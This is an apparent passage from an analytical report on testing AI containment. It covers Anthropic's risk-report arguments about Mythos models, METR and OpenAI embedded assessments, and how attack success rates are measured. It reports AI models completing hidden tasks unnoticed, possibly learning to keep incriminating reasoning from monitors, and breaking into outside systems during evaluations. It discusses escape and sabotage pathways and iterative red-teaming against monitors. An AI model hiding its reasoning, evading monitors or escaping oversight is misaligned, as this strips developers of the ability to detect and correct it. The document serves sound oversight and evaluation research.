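Anthropic likewise expected a real model to do worse than an informed human, because the model would know little about the safeguards and would get no feedback to practise on. The company says its later review relies to a significant extent on the model's ignorance of the safeguards. Its estimate of whether an attempt would succeed therefore depends partly on its assessment of the model.

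The model's ability to hide what it is doing matters most here. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview completed a hidden task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never done so. Anthropic judged that this ability was still low. It reasoned that an attempt is unlikely because the audit would probably have exposed bad intentions, and that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed because the monitors would probably catch it.

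One mistake could therefore raise both numbers in the product. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic is right about the model's ability to hide, in which case an attempt has a 0.5% chance of happening and a 5% chance of succeeding. Suppose that if Anthropic is wrong the figures are 5.5% and 55%. The averages are still 1% and 10%, as in the earlier example. But the overall risk is now

0.9 × 0.5% × 5% + 0.1 × 5.5% × 55% ≈ 0.33%,

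more than three times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the averages. Over nine tenths of it comes from the unlikely case in which Anthropic has misjudged the model.

Anthropic has a specific reason to worry about this. A technical error gave the code that scored the model in training access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Such training may teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. Anthropic did not know whether this had happened. Using a red team that already knows how to hide its work reduces the dependence on Anthropic's judgement, because it tests the safeguards against an attacker for whom that judgement would be wrong.

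### What each pathway depends on

Anthropic rated the reasons for thinking each pathway unlikely to cause major harm, and called all of them weak or moderate. The table gives the best rating on each side.

| Pathway | Reasons to think the model is benign | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging on safety research | Moderate | Moderate: people check its work |
| Sabotage of chosen experiments | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring |
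| Backdoors in code | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring and general security |
| Corrupted training data | Moderate | Weak |
| Escape to an outside computer | Moderate | Weak |
| Unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate, but only that it would not misuse the copy | Weak |

The argument that the risk is very low depends a fair amount on the safeguards for the first three pathways, but little for the last three. The last three include the two in which the model escapes oversight, which most people would expect a control setup to prevent. A containment test of those pathways would set aside most of the reasons for calling the risk very low and leave the weak ones.

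Anthropic also argued that a successful escape would not matter very much. It doubted that an escaped Mythos Preview could keep itself running, pay for computing power and stay hidden. It suggested that the benefit of catching a model in the act might outweigh the damage if the model succeeded. This may have been true in April, but the argument depends on the model's limits, so it gets weaker as models become more capable.

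Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Based on the evidence in the table, this is mainly a judgment about Mythos Preview's character.

### The August report's chain of claims

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered a larger deployment. Published in August, it assesses the company's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the section on misalignment, meaning goals or conduct the developer did not intend, concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model known only as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall and stayed inside the company. The report also adds two pathways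 to harm outside Anthropic, one through other AI developers and one through major governments.

The argument now has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Most of the rest of the argument relies on this claim, because Anthropic repeatedly treats the absence of evidence of bad conduct as evidence that none occurred. That inference works only if the models could not have hidden such conduct.

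Claims 2 to 6 divide misalignment into three kinds. The first is misalignment Anthropic already knows about, such as the recklessness it saw in the spring. The second, pervasive misalignment, would affect the model's conduct across a wide range of situations. The third, context-dependent misalignment, would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, Anthropic asks roughly whether the model has it, how much harm it would cause and whether the company would stop that harm.

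| Kind of misalignment | Does the model have it? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The middle row is closest to the situation a containment test assumes, in which the model is against the company all the time and nobody has noticed. Anthropic is also least confident in its safeguards in this case. It spends about twelve pages arguing that such a model is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) and less than one on whether the safeguards would work against it (Claim 6). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the company's reassurance about this case comes much more from the first argument than from the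 second.

Claim 5 makes a stronger case for the safeguards, but against a weaker opponent. Its argument about harm that Anthropic could reverse has four steps: a model that attacks will probably attack several times, many of the attacks will happen where monitors can see them, the monitors will catch at least one, and the company will then reverse the harm. Each step is plausible, but if each had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 66%.

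The first step is weaker than it appears. Anthropic had supported it in April with a short calculation. If a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). For large *n*, this chance peaks at about 37%, when *p* = 1/*n*, so there is at least a 63% chance that the model attacks either never or more than once.

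The calculation is correct, but the case where the model never attacks accounts for 37 of those 63 percentage points, and the monitors only matter if it does attack. If the model attacks at all, it attacks only once in about 58% of cases, and that share rises as attacks become rarer. Repeated attacks are more likely at higher rates. A model that would attack three times on average does so more than once in about 84% of the cases where it attacks at all. Anthropic adds that a model could hardly tune its rate to produce exactly one attack. That resolves the worry about a careful schemer, but a model that turns hostile only in rare circumstances would attack rarely without any tuning.

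The last two claims are that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the arguments for both unsatisfying. The argument for the first is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of other pathways.

### From "very low" to "low"

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". The company thought the evidence might still support the older rating. Neither term has a number attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold, or whether attempts had become more likely or the safeguards less adequate.

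Recent incidents had made it harder to be confident about the models' conduct. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it later counted four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When the August report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.

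Anthropic lists four main limitations of its argument. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four concern possible errors about the models, and Anthropic covers the limits of its monitoring separately in an appendix. This fits an argument that rests mainly on the models' properties. However, stronger covert capabilities would also weaken the case for the safeguards.

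### METR's review in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summed up their review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. These two judgements are compatible, because a reader can think parts of the argument are weak and still believe, from other evidence about the models, that catastrophe is unlikely.

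The review checked the report's reasoning but could not check the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had no independent way to discover whether the company had overstated how often its monitors raise an alarm. Mowshowitz's favourable view of the report, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

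Anthropic could also redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto slightly weakens a favourable review, because outsiders see only the reviews that the company allowed.

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It saw a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, and it could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

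## The access agreements for outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI

An outsider testing an AI company's safeguards can examine only what the company makes available and publish only what the contract permits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. The contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and to keep confidential both the contract terms and whatever they learned by using an unreleased model. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of their results, and some declined the payment.

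Those terms applied to people who tried out a model before its release. Containment testers also need to examine the company's internal monitors, logs and access rules. In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to let outside assessors into their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing, "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

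### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and have a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

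Anthropic uses this arrangement because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. The assessors therefore see the evidence, and the public gets their conclusions and whatever evidence Anthropic will release.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations,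 although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them. Records and interviews may be enough to estimate the pace of research, but a containment test requires someone to attack the safeguards.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it gives its other evaluators less access than METR has and narrower rights to publish. Accenture's work will include red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

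### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each working within its own agreed scope.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the most clearly defined task. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

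- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, snapshots of models taken during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. Apollo Research will publish one report on the training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

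METR's alignment assessment covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Both organizations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

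Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will embed researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less of an independent check than a public report on the company's safety claims would.

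Most of this work concerns whether the models would attempt harm. Only METR's planned monitor test and Apollo Research's claim about detectability directly address whether OpenAI would catch an attempt. Outside testers have reason to spend more time on that question, because METR found weaknesses in internal monitoring at both companies, during a three-week exercise at Anthropic in 2026 and a three-week test at OpenAI that it reported in October.

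### How the terms limit a tester's conclusions

The table compares METR's agreement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Embedded staff, six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models | Four claims about subverting oversight | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
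| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions of non-public information, and no published results on internal-only models |
| What the tester may disclose about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted material | Effects of redactions, refused statements and questions it could not assess | Refused requests and the effect of restrictions |

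**Scope.** If METR finds no hidden misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, that is evidence about that run, but only weak evidence about a smaller run with different rewards. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests for deception are good, but this would not establish that the models are honest. When the scope is agreed in advance, readers know what the assessor set out to examine and can more easily notice if a question is missing from the final report. However, the assessor may be unable to pursue a surprising lead. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

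Apollo Research's six people would put in roughly 100 person-weeks over four months if they all worked full time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Extra time helps with reviewing large numbers of transcripts, but it cannot make up for a system the assessor is not allowed to see.

Transluce works on site with workspace, devices and computing power supplied by OpenAI, and may run some of its own tools and tests. This protects unreleased models from theft, but it also means the assessor uses equipment owned by the company it is assessing. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, although OpenAI judges whether someone meets them.

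Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an employee said that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo Research would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, perhaps from logs. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. It also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only an insider would think to mention. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

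Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so someone with authority over the company will see the evidence even when the public does not. But everyone who would hear the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its connected foundation, and Transluce's only outside recourse is to tell the public that OpenAI refused.

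OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which usually bar people from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses until some time has passed. Without a cooling-off period, an employee of the assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to soften the assessment. Transluce and its staff are also taking no payment for the pilot.

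OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. The principles it published in September include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long given software makers similar notice, and the case for it is at least as good here, because an unfixed gap in a monitor helps anyone trying to get past it, including a model that can read the report. But the delay also means that readers learn about a weakness after it may already have mattered. A report should therefore include the date of the test and whether anyone has retested the repair.

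Transluce may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. Of all the terms, this restriction matters most for containment. If Transluce finds that the internal model deceives its overseers while the released models do not, the public report will contain only the better result. Yet the internal model may be more capable and may also have more access to OpenAI's systems.

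In the earlier example of a red team matched to the expected attacker, sound safeguards passed 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, so a pass was three times as likely if the safeguards were sound. Now suppose a company commissions three independent tests like this and can veto publication of the bad results. The public would see at least one pass 99.9% of the time if the safeguards were sound and about 66% of the time if they were weak, so seeing a pass would be only about 1.5 times as likely with sound safeguards. Giving up the veto removes this problem. Announcing each assessment beforehand also helps, because readers will notice if a promised report never appears.

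### What redaction did to METR's November assessment

In November, METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report, together with a longer assessment of the company's own research. Anthropic left all of METR's conclusions unchanged but removed most of what a reader would need to check them.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain below "a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative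 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean something like 1.5, and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Outsiders know the wording differed because METR had access to both versions, which is a benefit of the arrangement.

METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions about risk from its longer assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the redacted information.

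Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Readers can see the benchmark figures that formed part of the case:

| Analysis of benchmark scores | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
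| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On these numbers alone, the speed-up could be slight or nearly threefold. METR based its estimate of "about twice" partly on other evidence, some of which is not public. A reader who thinks 1.4 is closer to the truth cannot check whether the unpublished evidence would settle the question. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

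The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. Other experts are most useful in this situation because they might notice an interpretation that METR and Anthropic missed. The METR team was also not unanimous, and outsiders cannot judge whether the dissenters had the better argument.

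Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because evidence about what makes research faster could help others speed up their own, and spreading it could be dangerous. But a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation, so readers cannot tell from it whether the main concern was safety or competition.

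METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic did not use its redactions to hide this disagreement. A report on a containment test would do the equivalent if it disclosed that the red team got past a monitor but withheld the method. The public would learn that the monitor had failed but not whether the attack took ordinary skill or knowledge that no deployed model has, and those two cases call for very different responses.

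### The dispute over independence

Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic announced the details of METR's access, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges said that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gave. The evidence included METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this to accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

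The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, and a bank cannot end supervision because it dislikes a report. METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The October terms strengthen METR's position in any given assessment, but they do not oblige Anthropic to invite it back. If Anthropic ended the access, METR could still speak publicly. Ending it abruptly after a critical report would also look bad, which gives Anthropic a reason to behave well, though a weaker one than a legal duty.

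METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests that it is willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. It criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

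This shows that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. But METR agreed with the company about the overall level of risk in both May and November, so this doesn't show what it would do if it thought the danger was high. METR's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill would matter most if the two disagreed about the level of risk.

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement have focused on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo Research without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal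 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said no standards for embedded assessments existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, provides some groundwork for one, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions.

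Altman had promised "employee-like access", and the pilot does not provide it. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of the programme as a whole, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met a separate, looser commitment under a White House accord, but appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

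How much the narrower access matters depends on what an assessor wants to establish. Transluce can judge whether a test for deception is well designed without reading anyone's messages. But an assessor would probably need the messages or a candid conversation to find out whether engineers routinely ignore a monitor's alarms, and under OpenAI's terms the assessor could not publish that finding based on the conversation alone.

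Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, says Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Redaction affects whether a test can be repeated, because a second team must know the original settings and have similar access, and the company controls both.

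## Repeated attempts and the meaning of an attack success rate

Suppose the payments firm's red team tries forty times to copy the invented customer records, and only the last attempt works. The firm can report an attack success rate of 2.5%, because one attempt in forty succeeded, or 100%, because the red team reached its only target. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the safeguards.

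Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the same counting problems arise with an agent that steals records.

### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues use clinical trials to illustrate a kind of mistake that they argue is common in red-teaming studies. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these figures to judge how future patients will do. The 65% is an estimate, and the quantity being estimated, the survival rate among all such patients, is the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part.

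To say what an attack success rate estimates, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of goals the test goals represent, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two rates are then comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Running more attempts reduces random error but doesn't help meet either condition.

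The argument doesn't cover red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If the payments firm only wants to find and repair a gap, one successful attack is enough, and the firm doesn't need an attack success rate.

### Counting rules

The main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. For the older method, they generated one response to each request. For their own, they generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If each response has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* responses is

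1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is only 1%, a set of 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The newer method may still be better, but comparing 89% with 31% doesn't show that it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone would work. They sent one model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of some methods comes from the number of tries.

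The effect of repetition also depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the rate rises from 20% after one try to practically 100% after 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. Across most of the model settings they tried, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries varied widely.

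The result depends on the counting rule. Suppose a red team attacks ten targets ten times each. Every attempt succeeds against one target, and five succeed against another, including the first attempt. Against each of two more targets, only one attempt succeeds, and it isn't the first.

| Counting rule | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Share of targets that fall on the first attempt | 20% |
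| Share of all attempts that succeed | 17% |
| Share of targets that fall at least once in ten attempts | 40% |
| Share of targets that fall on all ten attempts | 10% |

The last rule is less common, but it helps separate dependable attacks from lucky ones. *The Great Pretender* (2026) varies the number of times an attack must work to count, from one to ten, and warns that the rate can drop sharply even though the attack hasn't changed.

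*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. Participants made 271,588 attempts, chose 67,634 of them to submit for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of attempts, yet participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once, but that success rates differed sharply between models. A company choosing a model needs to know how the rates differ, because the fact that every model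 failed at least once doesn't distinguish between them.

Anthropic reports both kinds of rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded on 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 scenarios. With the same independent 0.56% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in the weaker ones. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, all the successes came from one scenario out of 14. The developer would want to repair that scenario first, but could not tell from the overall rate of 0.54% that it existed.

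The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Mythos 5, the share of coding attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a company or a critic could still quote whichever figure supported their view of the safeguard.

### Mistakes by the judge

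Even with the same counting rule, two rates may not be comparable if the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system, the judge counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge labels more of the attacks on it as successes.

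In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between judges. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to a small open model 100 times each. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were found at least one for 50% of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

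Retries make a false positive more likely. If a judge mistakes one failed attempt in a hundred for a success, a hundred failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "breach". The payments firm mostly avoids this by counting records on an outside machine. A firm that has to judge whether code was sabotaged should have someone check every claimed success by hand, which is feasible because there are usually few.

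An attack success rate can also mislead if the attacker's goals are not clear violations. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that complying with one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as a failure of the models' safeguards. A containment test has the same problem if its "theft" consists of moving a file that the agent had permission to move.

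### Two permissions under one name

Red-team rules sometimes have to specify whether the red team may jailbreak iteratively. This can refer to two different permissions, and a test may reasonably include one without the other.

The red team is allowed to keep pressing the deployed model until it agrees to play the attacker. If the payments firm's model refuses to plan the theft, for example, the team can reword the request and ask again. These tries are only preparation in a containment test, which assumes a hostile model that wouldn't refuse its own plan, so there is little reason to limit them. In a jailbreak test, by contrast, getting the model to comply is the attack itself, and every try should count. Refusals are also a poor guide to what the model might do later. When Nguyen and colleagues took one response to each of 50 unaltered requests, the model they tested complied with none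 of them under the stricter judge, but it complied with half when they took a hundred responses to each.

Refusals should not count as successes for the safeguards. Suppose the model refuses to attack in 60 of 100 runs, attacks in the other 40 and gets through in four. The attack success rate is 4% of runs but 10% of attacks, and the 10% is the better estimate of how the safeguards would do against a hostile model. Even 10% may be too low if the model, after so much persuasion, attacks with less than its full ability, which is a failure of elicitation.

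The other permission is to refine an attack against a safeguard, using what the red team learns from each try. The number of tries matters a great deal because in deployment each one would give the monitor a chance to raise an alarm. The amount of feedback matters too. A red team might learn nothing, learn only that the monitor flagged an attempt, or read the monitor's reasons. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks which adapted over repeated tries accounted for most of the remaining successes against three Anthropic models, while the models almost completely resisted fixed disguises of harmful requests. Repeated edits with feedback made a similar difference in Anthropic's test of its training monitor.

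The number of attempts alone does not fully describe a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that near-copies of one attempt, independent attempts and attempts adapted to earlier results produce different success curves. Fifty near-copies might test little more than a single attempt would.

### When a failed attempt can end the deployment

Suppose each attempt to get past the payments firm's safeguards has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and nothing happens after a failure, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

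1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 50% chance that the monitor catches it, and that the firm then shuts the agent down for good. In the remaining 48% of cases the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent can try again. For the agent to succeed on its third attempt, for example, the first two must both fail unnoticed, which has a chance of 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.02. Adding up the chances for the first attempt, the second and so on gives

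0.02 / (1 − 0.48) = 0.02 / 0.52 ≈ 4%.

The agent gets fewer than two attempts on average, so allowing it to retry raises its chance of a breach only from 2% to about 4%. A red team that tried 50 times without consequences would have a 64% chance of reporting at least one breach.

The answer is sensitive to the catch rate. The table keeps the 2% chance of success and the limit of 50 attempts.

| Chance that the monitor catches an attempt | Chance that the agent succeeds first |
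| --- | --- |
| 0% | 64% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

The calculation depends on several assumptions. Both chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, so the agent doesn't learn and the staff don't become more suspicious. The attempts are independent and happen one at a time, and the firm acts on an alarm before the next attempt begins. An attempt can't both succeed and set off an alarm in time to matter. The shutdown is permanent and covers every copy of the agent.

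The assumption that attempts are independent is often the first to fail, because some routes are weaker than others. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five tasks was 57% on one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. If every attempt at every task had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded. The formula is therefore useful for reasoning about a test, but it should not replace running the repeated attempts.

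### Should the red team get free retries?

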